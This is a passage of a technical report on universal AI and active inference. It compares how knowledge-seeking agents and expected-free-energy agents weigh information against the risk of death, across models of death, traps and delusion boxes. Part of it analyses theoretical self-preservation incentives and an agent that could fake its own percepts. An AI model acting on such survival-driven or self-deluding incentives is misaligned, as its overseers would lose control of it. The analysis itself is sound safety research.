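The result extends from strings to environments. For every string, there is an environment that displays it and then repeats an end mark forever. Describing this environment takes only a constant number of bits more than describing the string. These environments alone make the entropy infinite. Each also produces different percepts from the others whatever the agent does, so an agent with an unlimited life expects to gain infinite information.

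The agent can still learn only a finite amount in any one environment. If ν is the true environment, the mixture ξ gives every sequence of percepts at least w(ν) times the probability that ν gives it. The logarithm of ν/ξ therefore never exceeds ln(1/w(ν)), which limits what the agent can learn there. The expected total is infinite because the agent can learn so much in complex environments, even though each one is improbable.

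Without discounting, an agent with an infinite K cannot rank a perfectly safe policy above one that leaves it a chance 1 − p of an infinite gain, because both have infinite value. A finite lifetime avoids this, since an agent that can observe N different percepts learns at most ln N nats per step. With four bits per percept, as in the gridworld, the limit is 2.77 nats per step, so K is at most 27.7 nats if the agent has ten steps left after the lever. Such an agent prefers pulling a lever worth one bit to never pulling it whenever the chance of death is below 2.5%, however ignorant it is.

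Within a finite look-ahead, K also tends to shrink. Leike and Hutter study an agent that seeks information when it expects to gain more than a threshold amount within its look-ahead, and otherwise seeks reward. The threshold falls over time. If it falls slowly enough relative to the growing look-ahead, the proportion of steps the agent spends exploring tends to zero. So even with a universal prior, an agent can reach a point where it expects to learn little within its look-ahead. A KL-KSA at that point would have little reason to refuse a dangerous but informative action.

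No computer can calculate these values exactly. Leike and Hutter show that a program can find a policy whose value is within any chosen margin of the best, but only in the limit. The program can give a preliminary answer at any time, and its answer eventually becomes accurate, but there is no way to tell when it has. An agent may be able to correct an early mistake in an ordinary choice, but if it pulls a lethal lever because the program has so far underestimated K, it may die before the estimate is corrected.

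### Why noise changes the answer

For the Shannon-KSA, which seeks percepts that are hard to predict, the value of a policy is the entropy of the whole sequence of percepts:

V(π) = −Σ_e ξ(e | π) ln ξ(e | π)

Expanding the logarithm in the KL-KSA's formula shows how the two are related:

V(Shannon) = V(KL) + Σ_ν w(ν) Ent(ν)

where Ent(ν) is the entropy that the percepts would have if the agent knew that ν was true. The extra term measures noise, and is the counterpart of ambiguity in expected free energy. For the first press of the button, the Shannon-KSA's value is 0.693 nats, of which 0.368 is information about the hypotheses and 0.325 is noise. In a deterministic environment, the extra term is zero and the agents agree, as Aslanides and colleagues point out.

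The KL-KSA and the Shannon-KSA can choose differently in Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. The odds are the same under every hypothesis, so the KL-KSA gains no information from the outcome and declines to play if K is above zero. The Shannon-KSA values the outcome at its full entropy, 0.451 nats. Offered a single chance to play, it accepts if it expects less than 2.70 nats of entropy from the rest of its life, because a one-in-six chance of losing that amounts to an expected loss of less than 0.451 nats. The agent that minimises expected free energy had the same numerical limit for Λ when it counted survival as part of the hidden state.

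The KL-KSA has a reason to play roulette if it doesn't know the odds. If the revolver is equally likely to contain one bullet or five, the shot yields an expected 0.243 nats of information, because surviving suggests one bullet and dying suggests five. The chance of death is 0.5, so the agent plays if K is below about 0.49 nats.

A safe source of noise can keep a Shannon-KSA alive and make it less reckless than a KL-KSA. Orseau warns in the MIRI interview that a Shannon-KSA may stare at a detuned television forever. If the screen shows one of two equally likely patterns at each step, watching it yields 0.693 nats per step, more than a round of Russian roulette. The noise never runs out, so the agent would always lose future information by dying. A KL-KSA ignores the screen, and once it has learned everything it safely can, it accepts any danger from which it might still learn something.

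Leike and Hutter describe another way to mislead the Shannon-KSA, using an environment that might end. Two hypotheses are equally likely. Action α produces a percept with probability 0.1, and that percept reveals which hypothesis is true. Action β produces a percept with probability 0.5, but the percept is the same under both hypotheses. If either action produces no percept, the environment ends. If the agent applies its formula only to the percepts, without correcting for the missing probability, α is worth 0.300 nats and β is worth 0.347, so the agent chooses β even though it provides no information about which hypothesis is true.

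To avoid this problem, Leike and Hutter rescale the probabilities of the percepts so that they add up to one. Action α is then worth 0.693 nats and β is worth zero, so the agent chooses α, the informative action. But the rescaling also leaves out the chance that the environment ends. The agent prefers α even though α ends the environment 90% of the time, compared with 50% for β.

### An agent whose code can be changed

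The lever kills an agent by leaving it with a constant percept. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider another danger, in which the environment can read and overwrite the agent's program. At each step, an external computer runs whatever code the environment contains. The agent dies if something replaces its code with a program that no longer pursues its goal. The environment also contains a "delusion box", which lets the agent alter its percepts before they reach it.

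Their knowledge-seeking agent is an early version that assumes a deterministic environment. Each hypothesis is a computer program with a prior weight, and ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that fit the history h. The agent's utility is −ρ(h), so it tries to rule out as much prior weight as possible. It counts this utility only at a single future step, which is always the same number of steps ahead. Aslanides and colleagues call an agent with this kind of utility a Square-KSA. Orseau says in the MIRI interview that this agent works only in deterministic worlds and can mistake noise for information.

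In Statement 4, Ring and Orseau argue that such an agent will not consistently use the delusion box. The box can show the agent any percepts it likes, but every environment that contains a box fits those percepts equally well. Faking percepts therefore cannot reduce ρ(h) below the total weight of all these environments. If their total weight were 0.1 and the true environment's weight were 0.0001, the agent could lower ρ(h) only to 0.1 by faking percepts, but could approach 0.0001 by studying the real world. The argument assumes an idealised agent that forecasts with the true environment and measures its knowledge against the original prior. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agent to behave similarly but do not prove it.

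Ring and Orseau then ask whether the threat of having its code replaced would make the agent care only about survival. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can come to behave as if its only goal were to preserve its code, since it can give itself the maximum reward for as long as it exists. In Statement 7, they claim that this is not true of the knowledge-seeking agent. To simplify the argument, they substitute an agent that scores a point whenever a percept differs from its prediction. If an agent with replaced code receives only predictable percepts, it must survive to score. But survival does not guarantee a score, because a living agent can also receive percepts that it predicted, so the agent's goal is not the same as survival.

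This argument is weaker than a theorem, as Ring and Orseau acknowledge by presenting "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. It shows that two utility functions differ, not that two agents would behave differently in every environment. Where survival is difficult and each extra step of life brings new information, the two agents could act alike for a long time. The assumption about predictable percepts also matters, because the agent would have less reason to protect its code if informative percepts still reached the history after the code was replaced.

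Ring and Orseau conclude that mortality makes the knowledge-seeking agent "somewhat more timorous", since it must survive to go on choosing informative actions. They do not measure the effect, but the lever can give an idea of its size. Because their environments are deterministic, a chance p of death means that programs with a total weight of p would kill the agent. Surviving or dying therefore rules out some programs too. If the agent could also carry out ten safe tests, each of which would halve ρ(h), the expected value of ρ(h) would be

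never pulling the lever: 1/1024

pulling it first: p²/2 + (1 − p)²/2048

In this original calculation, the Square-KSA pulls the lever only if p is below about 3%, while a KL-KSA that also learned from its own survival would accept up to about 16%. The Square-KSA is more cautious because its objective depends on the weight it fails to rule out. An early death leaves much of that weight in place, and even a small chance of this can matter more than the benefit of one more answer.

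### Traps that teach nothing

Orseau and colleagues reported in 2013 that the KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. They define the agent for any countable set of stochastic environments and any prior over them, but focus on all computable stochastic environments, with a prior based on Solomonoff's. In the MIRI interview, Orseau describes a trap as a place where the agent would observe the same thing whatever it did. An agent that wanted only to predict its future correctly might jump in, because it could then predict everything. A knowledge-seeking agent gives such an action no value.

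If the agent knows what it will observe in the trap, all its hypotheses predict the same observations, so the information gain is zero at every step. Any policy with a positive expected gain therefore has a higher value. In terms of the lever, the trap is a gamble with p equal to 1 and I equal to zero, so the agent refuses it for any K above zero. If K is also zero, the agent has no reason to stay out.

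An agent that avoids such traps may still accept danger, because an action can be both informative and fatal. Pulling the lever leads to a trap with probability p but also provides 0.693 nats of information, so the agent with K at 2 nats accepts up to a 35% chance of death. The KL-KSA would also walk into a library with no exit if it expected to learn more there than outside. The library would not be the kind of trap that Orseau describes as long as the agent kept learning about its environment from the books. A locked room with a television showing only static would be such a trap for the KL-KSA, though the Shannon-KSA might choose to enter it.

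The agent must also recognise the trap. It avoids a door that it knows leads to one, but it may go through a door to find out whether it does. Suppose that it gives credence c to a door leading to a trap, and otherwise expects an empty room from which it can return. Going through would settle the question, so the information gain is h(c), the entropy of the agent's belief about the door. The expected loss is cK. If K is 2 nats, the agent prefers going through to never doing so when c is below about 0.31, even though there is nothing else behind the door to learn.

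## How the definition of death changes both answers

So far, this report has modelled death as a state that the agent cannot leave, in which the same percept repeats forever. Death can also be modelled as the end of all percepts. The two definitions are equivalent for an agent that maximises reward, as long as being dead gives a reward of exactly zero, but not for the two agents compared here. The choice of definition can halve what a knowledge-seeking agent expects to learn from a dangerous test, and it can make an agent that minimises expected free energy prefer an early death to a long life.

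### Two definitions of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter set out both definitions in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. One uses semimeasures, which are like probability distributions except that the probabilities can add up to less than one. AIXI needs semimeasures because its hypotheses include every program that might be producing its percepts, and some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can determine which programs these are, so AIXI cannot filter them out.

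The semimeasure loss is the missing probability. After a history h and an action a, it is

L = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

where the sum runs over every possible next percept e. If ν gives red a probability of 0.6 and green 0.3, and no other percept is possible, the loss is 0.1. Martin and colleagues interpret this as a 10% chance that the agent dies at this step. Their reason is that an agent is formally a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. If no percept arrives, the rule has no input, so the agent never acts again.

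Under the other definition, death is the inescapable state from the earlier sections, which Martin and colleagues call a death-state. The percept that repeats there, the death-percept, consists of an observation and a reward, and only the reward matters to a reward-maximiser.

Theorem 5 connects the two definitions. It applies to any environment with missing probability, and it adds a death-percept that has exactly that probability, gives a reward of zero and repeats forever once it appears. Every policy then has the same value in the new environment as in the old one. Percept sequences in which the agent is still alive have the same probability in both environments, so they contribute equally to the expected reward. The new environment also has sequences that end in the death-percept, but these contribute nothing. An agent that uses semimeasures therefore acts as if death gave a reward of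 zero, even though nobody specified that reward.

Theorems 7 and 8 concern an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately (Theorem 7). Such an action has a value of zero, and the theorem assumes that at least one action has a nonzero value, which must then be positive. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes a certainly fatal action whenever one is available, because zero is greater than any negative total (Theorem 8).

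In an invented example, an agent has ten steps left and receives a reward of 0.8 at each, so living is worth 8 and dying immediately is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward would not normally change which policy is best, because every policy would lose the same amount. Here, living falls to −2 while death stays at 0, so the agent chooses to die. An explicit death-state prevents this if its reward also falls from 0 to −1. Being dead for ten steps is then worth −10, and living is still better by 8.

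Martin and colleagues suggest that this effect could serve as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of continuing to improve itself. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design problem.

### A knowledge-seeker without a last percept

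The KL-KSA maximizes information gain instead of reward. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) writes this agent's objective in the notation of active inference and measures its information gain as a divergence. A divergence is never negative, so the reasoning behind Theorem 7 applies to the KL-KSA. An action that is certain to end all percepts has a value of zero, so the agent prefers any action that it expects to learn from.

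This step is an inference, since Theorem 7 concerns an agent that already knows its environment and so has nothing to learn. But the proof requires only that certain death has zero value and some alternative has positive value. A KL-KSA meets both conditions as long as its remaining information K is above zero.

Theorem 5 does not carry over to a KL-KSA in the same way. Its proof works because the death-percept gives no reward, but a death-percept can be informative to a KL-KSA. Suppose an agent considers a liquid equally likely to be a poison that always kills or a harmless drink, and can drink it now or never. The following calculations are original to this report.

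If death produces a percept, the agent learns the answer by drinking, whether it lives or dies. The test yields 0.693 nats and has a 50% chance of losing K, so the agent drinks when K is below 1.39 nats. If death produces no percept, the agent learns the answer only if it survives. The test then yields 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.347 nats, so the agent drinks only when K is below 0.69 nats.

The difference is larger when the agent thinks that poison is unlikely. If c is its credence that the liquid is poison, the agent drinks when

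with a death-percept: h(c) > cK

with no percept: −(1 − c) ln(1 − c) > cK

where h(c) is the entropy of its belief about the liquid. With c at 0.01, the limit on K is 5.60 nats with a death-percept and 0.995 nats without one. An agent that strongly expects to survive hardly changes its beliefs when it does, so most of the expected information comes from the small chance of dying. Without a death-percept, the limit on K never exceeds 1 nat for any c. An agent that could still learn 2 nats by safe means would therefore refuse the test at every c. The same agent went through the door that might lead to a trap whenever c was below about 0.31, because the trap gave it percepts.

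For the KL-KSA, the two definitions agree when the chance of death is the same under every hypothesis, as in Russian roulette with known odds. The agent then learns nothing about its environment from the death-percept, and its expected loss from dying is pK under either definition. The definitions still differ for the Shannon-KSA, which values the uncertainty of the percept itself. Without a death-percept, one round of roulette is worth 0.152 nats to it instead of 0.451, so it plays only if it expects less than 0.91 nats of entropy from the rest of its life, down from 2.70.

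A death-percept gives the agent credit for knowledge it can never use. This credit is consistent with the KL-KSA's objective, but most physical deaths don't produce such a percept. A poison that stops an animal's brain also stops the animal from registering the result. Someone who wants a knowledge-seeking agent to explore carefully therefore has a reason to model death as the absence of percepts. Under Ring and Orseau's definition, the agent dies when its code is replaced. Percepts can still arrive after the replacement, so the value of the poison test depends on whether they count.

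When percepts are missing, the way the agent measures information also matters. Aslanides and colleagues, Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and the value formula given earlier all use the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The average fall in entropy equals the average divergence when the probabilities of all percepts add up to one, but the two may differ when some of the probability is missing.

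Suppose that an agent is 90% sure that a liquid is a poison that kills nine times in ten, and gives the remaining 10% to the liquid being harmless. It expects to survive drinking it with probability 0.19. Survival would greatly change its beliefs, reducing its credence in poison to 47%, but would also make it less certain, raising the entropy of its beliefs from 0.325 to 0.692 nats. With a death-percept, the expected divergence and the expected fall in entropy are both 0.194 nats. Without one, the expected divergence is 0.108 nats, but the expected fall in entropy is −0.070 nats. An agent that uses the entropy version can therefore expect a negative gain from a test that it might survive, and Theorem 7 no longer applies to it.

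Rescaling the probabilities so that none is missing, as Leike and Hutter do, would hide this danger. Under both hypotheses, the rescaled probability of surviving the drink is 1, so the agent expects neither to die nor to learn anything. If the poison always kills, the rescaling fails because it requires dividing zero by zero. Agents that keep the missing probability but never observe their own deaths have a related problem. Martin and colleagues show that such an agent grows more confident that its environment is safe as it survives real dangers.

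### When dying early lowers expected free energy

Expected free energy, G, has the opposite sign. One of the forms that Sajid and colleagues give for G is the sum of risk, which is a divergence, and ambiguity, which is an average entropy. If there are finitely many possible outcomes and the prior preferences C add up to one, neither term can be negative, so G can't be negative either.

Information gain does not change this, although the other form of G subtracts it. The information gained from an outcome cannot exceed the outcome's entropy, and the expected surprise relative to C is at least as large as that entropy. A step therefore scores zero at best, when the agent's forecast matches C and the hidden state fully determines the outcome. Any other step adds to the total.

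If death merely ends the sum, a plan that kills the agent early has fewer non-negative terms, so it never scores worse than a plan that starts the same way and continues. Theorem 8 uses the same reasoning, if G is treated as a negative reward. Applying it to expected free energy is again an inference, and the figures below are original to this report.

If we remove survival from the agent's outcomes in the lever example, C covers only the three sights (A, B and nothing), each with a preferred probability of 1/3. A step in which the agent leaves the lever alone and sees nothing then adds ln 3, or 1.10 nats, to its expected free energy. Ten such steps add 10.99 nats, but if the agent dies after the first, the total is only 1.10. Learning reduces the amount each step adds but cannot bring it to zero. A step that answers a yes-or-no question still adds 0.41 nats.

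The problem gets worse when the agent can distinguish more percepts. If the gridworld's sixteen possible percepts are all equally preferred, a step in which the agent knows exactly what it will see adds ln 16, or 2.77 nats, to expected free energy. This happens because C spreads the same total probability over more outcomes, even if the agent's life is no less pleasant.

The expected free energy of a step also depends on the additive constant that Sajid and colleagues leave open in an agent's log preferences. If every plan covers the same number of steps, this constant changes every score by the same amount. If death shortens some plans, the constant changes the scores of longer plans by more. Suppose a programmer adds b nats to each log preference without rescaling. An idle step for the agent with three sights then has an expected free energy of 1.10 − b nats. The agent prefers an early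 death if b is below 1.10 and a long life if b is above it. Rescaling C to add up to one fixes the constant at a value where the expected free energy of a step can never be negative.

With continuous outcomes, such as temperatures, even the unit of measurement can matter. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, and expressing the quantity in a unit a thousand times smaller raises its entropy by ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats. This adds 6.91 nats to the ambiguity in G at every step. If the sum of G over steps stopped at death, changing from degrees to thousandths of a degree could switch an agent's preference from living to dying.

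Standard active inference avoids these results because its plans cover a fixed number of steps. A dead agent must still have an outcome at each remaining step, and C gives that outcome a probability. If C(dead) is 0.001, the preference term, −ln C, is 6.91 nats higher for each step the agent is dead than for each step it is alive. The problem arises when a programmer stops a simulation at death and adds up only the steps the agent completed. Stronger preferences among the living outcomes would not help, because C's probabilities sum to one and so the preference term for a living step can't be negative. For the agent to protect its survival, its model must include death as an outcome, and C must give death a lower probability than living.

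In the poison test, suppose that poison and a harmless drink are equally likely, that C(dead) is 0.001 and that the agent looks one step ahead. Drinking adds 3.45 nats of expected surprise and yields 0.693 nats of information, so the agent refuses. It would drink only if C(dead) were above 0.2. If death were not an outcome but instead ended the sum, the agent would drink, and would prefer a liquid that it knew to be fatal.

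### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability, or semimeasure loss, means death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with a real chance of dying. A program that stops producing output may just have failed to predict what comes next. On this view, the missing probability represents ignorance, and the agent should consider every way of distributing it among the possible futures. Each way gives a probability distribution, and together these distributions form a credal set.

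To choose an action, the agent needs a single value from this set. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for these semimeasures equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives. An invented case with two outcomes shows how it works. Red has a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 10, green has a probability of 0.3 and a utility of 4, and the remaining 0.2 is missing. The agent gets at least 4 whichever outcome occurs, and it gets another 6 with a probability of at least 0.5. The Choquet integral is

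4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 7

This expected utility assumes that all the missing probability goes to green. If the missing probability instead meant death, with a utility of zero, the expected utility would be 6.2. Rescaling the two known probabilities to add up to one would give 7.75.

Adding a constant to both utilities changes the Choquet integral by the same constant. If both utilities fall by 11, to −1 and −7, the integral also falls by 11, from 7 to −4. Under the death interpretation, death stays fixed at zero, so it goes from being worse than both outcomes to being better than both. The value falls by only 8.8, from 6.2 to −2.6, because the missing 0.2 of probability is assigned to death, whose utility does not change.

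Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations give a policy the same value when rewards are never negative and a reward of zero is possible, because the worst possible future then gives zero reward forever, as death does. Their "perilous" environment shows how much can change when zero is not a possible reward. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before giving any reward, and otherwise gives 2. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's.

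If the interaction's end means death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the perilous one is worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter observe that the Choquet integral gives the perilous policy a value higher than 2/3. That value is 4/3 by an original calculation, so the perilous policy is better than the safe one. The integral assigns the missing probability to the worst possible future, but that future still gives a reward of 1 at every step. An agent that is pessimistic about its ignorance therefore takes a risk here that it would refuse if it believed it might die.

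We can apply the same reasoning to the two agents, although Wyeth and Hutter do not. If the KL-KSA's gain at each step is a divergence, its worst future is one in which it learns nothing more. It therefore values missing probability as it would value death without a percept. For the agent that minimises G and prefers three sights equally, the worst future adds 1.10 nats to G at every remaining step. Dying early no longer lowers G, so the incentive to die disappears.

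That protection depends on pessimism, which Wyeth and Hutter do not claim to have justified. Ignorance does not require an agent to assume the worst. An agent that assumed the best would value the perilous policy at 2, as if the interaction could never end. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that rescaling the probabilities in a philosophically justified way might be an alternative.

### Whether death is quiet

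Researchers have argued that agents that try to maximise the entropy, or variety, of their future actions and states will naturally try to stay alive. Their experiments model death as a state with zero entropy for the rest of time, which makes death uneventful. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects to this as a picture of physical death.

Kiefer replies that dying breaks down the boundary between an agent and its environment, which raises entropy towards the limit of thermal equilibrium. He argues that in a physically realistic model, death should attract an agent that maximises entropy, unless the agent already distinguishes itself from its surroundings. On his account, the apparent survival instinct comes from how the modeller has divided the world into actions and states.

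The objection has less force against agents that value only their percepts. A corpse may have many possible physical states, but an agent whose sensors no longer work receives no evidence of them. The objection could apply to the Shannon-KSA if percepts continued after death. In the gridworld, completely random percepts have an entropy of 2.77 nats per step, the most that any life could offer, so the Shannon-KSA would have no reason to avoid a death that produced them. The KL-KSA would gain nothing from such noise if every hypothesis predicted it equally well. But if its hypotheses made different predictions about what followed death, it could learn which was true by dying, as in the poison test.

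In active inference, Kiefer locates the survival instinct in the preferences, because departures from the agent's preferred conditions have a high free energy. An original calculation gives this view qualified support. Suppose that death could leave the agent in any of 100 equally likely conditions, each of which the agent would observe and count as a hidden state. If C divides a total probability of 0.001 equally among them, each condition is ln 100, or 4.61 nats, more surprising than a single death outcome with the full 0.001. Observing which condition has occurred also yields 4.61 nats of state information, so G does not change and the greater entropy does not make death more attractive.

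This holds only if the programmer fixes the total preferred probability of death. If each of the 100 conditions had a preferred probability of 0.001, C(dead) would be 0.1 and the survival log-odds Λ would fall from 6.91 to 2.20 nats. A one-in-six chance of death would then carry a penalty of 0.37 nats, less than the 0.451 nats the agent gains by finding out whether it survived, so it would play Russian roulette.

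## The same gambles scored by both agents

At the lever, each agent weighs 0.693 nats of information against its expected loss from dying. For an agent that minimises expected free energy (G) one step ahead, this loss is pΛ, where p is the chance of death and Λ is the survival log-odds. For the KL-KSA, it is pK, where K is the remaining information. The first agent therefore accepts a chance of death up to 0.693/Λ, and the KL-KSA up to 0.693/K.

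### One answer at different prices

The thresholds in this table and the later ones are original calculations. They assume that the agent must pull the lever now or never, that it gets the answer even if it dies, and that only information about A and B counts.

| Agent | Cost of dying (nats) | Highest p accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises G, C(dead) = 0.048 | Λ = 3.0 | 23% |
| Minimises G, C(dead) = 0.001 | Λ = 6.9 | 10% |
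| Minimises G, C(dead) = one in a million | Λ = 13.8 | 5% |
| KL-KSA, almost finished learning | K = 0.5 | any |
| KL-KSA, about ten yes-or-no questions left | K = 7 | 10% |
| KL-KSA, about 144 yes-or-no questions left | K = 100 | 0.7% |

The KL-KSA is bolder than the one-step agent when K is below Λ and more cautious when K is above it. The size of the answer does not affect this comparison, because it scales both agents' limits by the same factor. A KL-KSA with much to learn can be very cautious. To make the one-step agent as cautious as a KL-KSA with a K of 100 nats, a designer would have to set C(dead) to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

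The first row applies an ordinary modelling choice to a lethal gamble. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), which extends active inference to agents that plan around their future beliefs, describes a difference of three nats, or odds of about 20 to 1, as a strong preference. An agent given that strong a preference for life over death would accept a 23% chance of death for one bit of information, a higher risk than in Russian roulette.

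Either agent will accept certain death to learn the answer to a question with enough possible answers. If a question has N equally likely answers, learning the answer is worth ln N nats. The one-step agent will accept death if N is greater than the odds of life to death in C. When C(dead) is 0.001, these odds are 999 to 1, so 1,000 equally likely answers are just enough. The KL-KSA will accept death for any answer worth more than K.

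Da Costa and colleagues regard caution as an advantage of G over reward plus information gain, but they accept that a designer can also produce caution by tuning the reward function. An agent that maximizes reward plus information gain, with ln C as its reward, has the same limits as the one-step agent in the table.

*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) describes a way to set the minimum amount of information an agent must gain. A multiplier on the information term rises until the agent's plans meet this minimum. A multiplier of one gives ordinary expected free energy. The paper tests the idea in a grid where a cue, several steps off the route, reveals which of two goal cells holds the reward. The standard agent never visits the cue, because the delay outweighs the value of the information. The constrained agent visits it on every trial if the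 minimum is high enough.

At the lever, such a requirement could override a strong preference for survival. Suppose p is 0.5 and C(dead) is 0.001. Pulling the lever incurs a penalty of 3.45 nats and gains 0.693 nats of information, so the standard agent refuses. If the lever were the only source of the required information, a multiplier of about 5 would be enough to make the constrained agent pull it. Unless the designer capped the multiplier, no finite Λ would guarantee a refusal.

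### Equal foresight

The table compares an agent that looks one step ahead with one that may take a lifetime to collect its K. It would be fairer to give both agents the same number of steps. *Scaling active inference* (2019) defines the G of a policy as a sum over all its steps, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines the knowledge-seeker's value up to a finite horizon, so both definitions allow this.

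Over T steps, the agent that minimises G pulls the lever only if I is greater than p(TΛ + K), while the KL-KSA pulls it whenever I is greater than pK. TΛ is positive if C favours life at all. So if both agents have equal foresight and the same K, and only information about the hypotheses counts, the agent that minimises G never pulls the lever when the KL-KSA would not.

The gap between the two limits depends on how fast the agent can learn. In the gridworld with sixteen possible percepts, no step can provide more than 2.77 nats. If C(dead) is 0.001, each step of being dead carries a penalty of 6.91 nats from preferences alone. The KL-KSA's limit is then at least 3.5 times as high as the other agent's, unless the KL-KSA already accepts any p. An agent with a camera could in principle learn far more than 6.91 nats per step, and the two limits would then be nearly equal.

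The two agents also accept different risks of death at the dangerous door to a more informative room. The KL-KSA with ten steps to live went through if the chance of death was below 63%. An agent that minimises G with C(dead) at 0.001 gains the same 17 nats if it survives, but if it dies it loses 69 nats of preferences as well as the 27 nats it would have learned inside. It therefore goes through only if the chance of death is below 18%.

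Some agents have no fixed horizon and instead give less weight to later steps. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, write G in this discounted form for an agent that can never move again once it runs out of energy. Its preferences are uniform over all states except those with zero energy, which have a low preferred probability. They note that the score assigned to running out of energy determines how the agent balances exploration and caution.

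With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for permanent death is 100 times Λ, or 691 nats when C(dead) is 0.001 and 1,382 nats when it is one in a million. Even ignoring the information it would lose by dying, the agent would pull the lever only if p were below about 0.1% in the first case and 0.05% in the second.

### When survival counts as information

These limits change if the agent's information gain about its hidden state includes learning whether it survived. The next table includes this information at every step, as the standard calculation does, and keeps C(dead) at 0.001.

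| Steps (T) | K (nats) | Minimises G, A or B only | Minimises G, survival also counted | KL-KSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 16.5% | any p |
| 10 | 7 | 0.91% | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.088% | 0.46% | 0.69% |
| 200 | 400 | 0.039% | 0.20% | 0.17% |

In the last row, the agent that minimises G is the bolder one. Leaving aside the information it might lose, this agent prefers any chance of death below about 0.27% to perfect safety. The KL-KSA's limit falls below 0.27% when K is above 255 nats, so above that value the agent that minimises G becomes the bolder of the two, whatever the number of steps.

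A weaker preference for life makes the reversal much easier. If C makes living only twice as likely as dying, the agent that minimises G becomes the bolder of the two when K exceeds about 0.9 nats.

The reversal almost disappears if the agent carries its observations forward and so counts its survival only once. With ten steps and C(dead) at 0.001, K would have to exceed 10^29 nats for the reversal to occur. The designer can also leave out state information and keep only the information about the model's parameters, as *Scaling active inference* does in its experiments, where the agent observes the state of the environment directly. Such an agent would have the limits in the column for A or B only.

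### Through a lifetime

An agent's willingness to pull the lever can change as it learns. Suppose it can safely answer ten yes-or-no questions, one per step, and unexpectedly gets one chance to pull the lever. The KL-KSA accepts up to a 10% risk of death at the start, up to 20% with five questions left, and certain death after the last question.

A one-step agent with C(dead) at 0.001 also starts with a limit of 10%, but keeps it throughout. For an agent with the same C(dead) that always looks ten steps ahead, the limit rises only from 0.91% to 1.00% as the safe questions run out.

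A fixed deadline makes both agents bolder, because an agent that dies near the end loses less. In the earlier case of two safe tests and one lethal test, each test is worth 0.693 nats, and the lethal test gives its answer only if the agent survives. The agent that minimises G would accept up to a 3.0% chance of death if it had to take the lethal test first, because it might then be dead for all three steps, and up to 9.1% if it took the test last. It therefore has the same reason to wait as the KL-KSA, but unlike the KL-KSA, it still loses Λ if it dies at the last step.

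K can also rise. A surprising percept, such as a green flash from the lamp after a red one, can make the agent less certain. If safe tests can resolve the new uncertainty, K rises and the KL-KSA becomes more cautious again. But a Bayesian agent's uncertainty about a fixed set of hypotheses falls on average, so such surprises won't reliably keep it cautious.

Λ can also change if the agent learns its preferences from experience. Da Costa and colleagues' synthesis of active inference on discrete state-spaces describes how an agent can learn which outcomes each state produces by counting how often they occur together. If a programmer applied the same kind of counting to C, starting with 999 counts for being alive and one for being dead, another 9,000 steps of life would lower C(dead) from 0.001 to 0.0001. Λ would rise from 6.91 to 9.21 nats, and the one-step limit would fall from 10% to 7.5%.

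This agent would become more careful the longer it lived, but its early steps could be dangerous if it had no initial preference for life. If it started with one count for each outcome, it would pull the lever at any p on its first step, and it would have to live for about 1,000 steps before its limit fell to 10%.

### What the published equivalences support

When Λ is zero, the two agents follow the same rule at the lever. Whether a knowledge-seeking agent is simply an active-inference agent without preferences depends partly on what "without preferences" means, since the phrase has several possible meanings. Three papers connect the two theories formally, but none analyses a lethal gamble.

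*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, by Biehl and co-authors, provides the closest connection between the two agents. It separates active inference into parts that update beliefs, evaluate actions and choose between them. The agent can then evaluate actions by expected free energy or another motivation, such as knowledge-seeking, without changing how it forms its beliefs. If the environment's state is defined as the whole history of actions and percepts, the belief updates are the same as those of the universal agents that Aslanides and colleagues describe.

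The paper also shows that the information about model parameters in some versions of G is identical to the information gain that the KL-KSA seeks, so the tables above can use the same I and K for both agents. This result does not establish how the other parts of G affect a decision about death. The paper mostly sets aside the divergence from preferred outcomes because that term represents goals supplied from outside. That leaves the information about parameters minus the ambiguity.

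Removing that divergence is different from making C uniform, and it can make death attractive. Suppose an agent's sensor is known to give a wrong reading one time in ten, so each step of life carries 0.325 nats of ambiguity. If the agent has ten steps left and expects to learn 2 nats about its environment, living scores 2 − 3.25 = −1.25 nats, where higher is better. A death-state with one unchanging percept has no ambiguity and scores zero, so the agent prefers to die at once. A KL-KSA with the same K would refuse a death that taught it nothing. With a uniform C, the divergence would reward varied percepts by at least as much as ambiguity penalises them, so this incentive to die would disappear.

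*Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) removes the preferences differently, by setting the expected log preference to zero. The agent then maximises information gain. Statisticians call this optimal Bayesian design and use it to choose the most informative experiment. A uniform C has the same effect when every plan covers the same number of steps, because it adds the same constant to each plan's score.

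For the lever, the uniform C must cover death as well as life, unlike the preferences that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote use.

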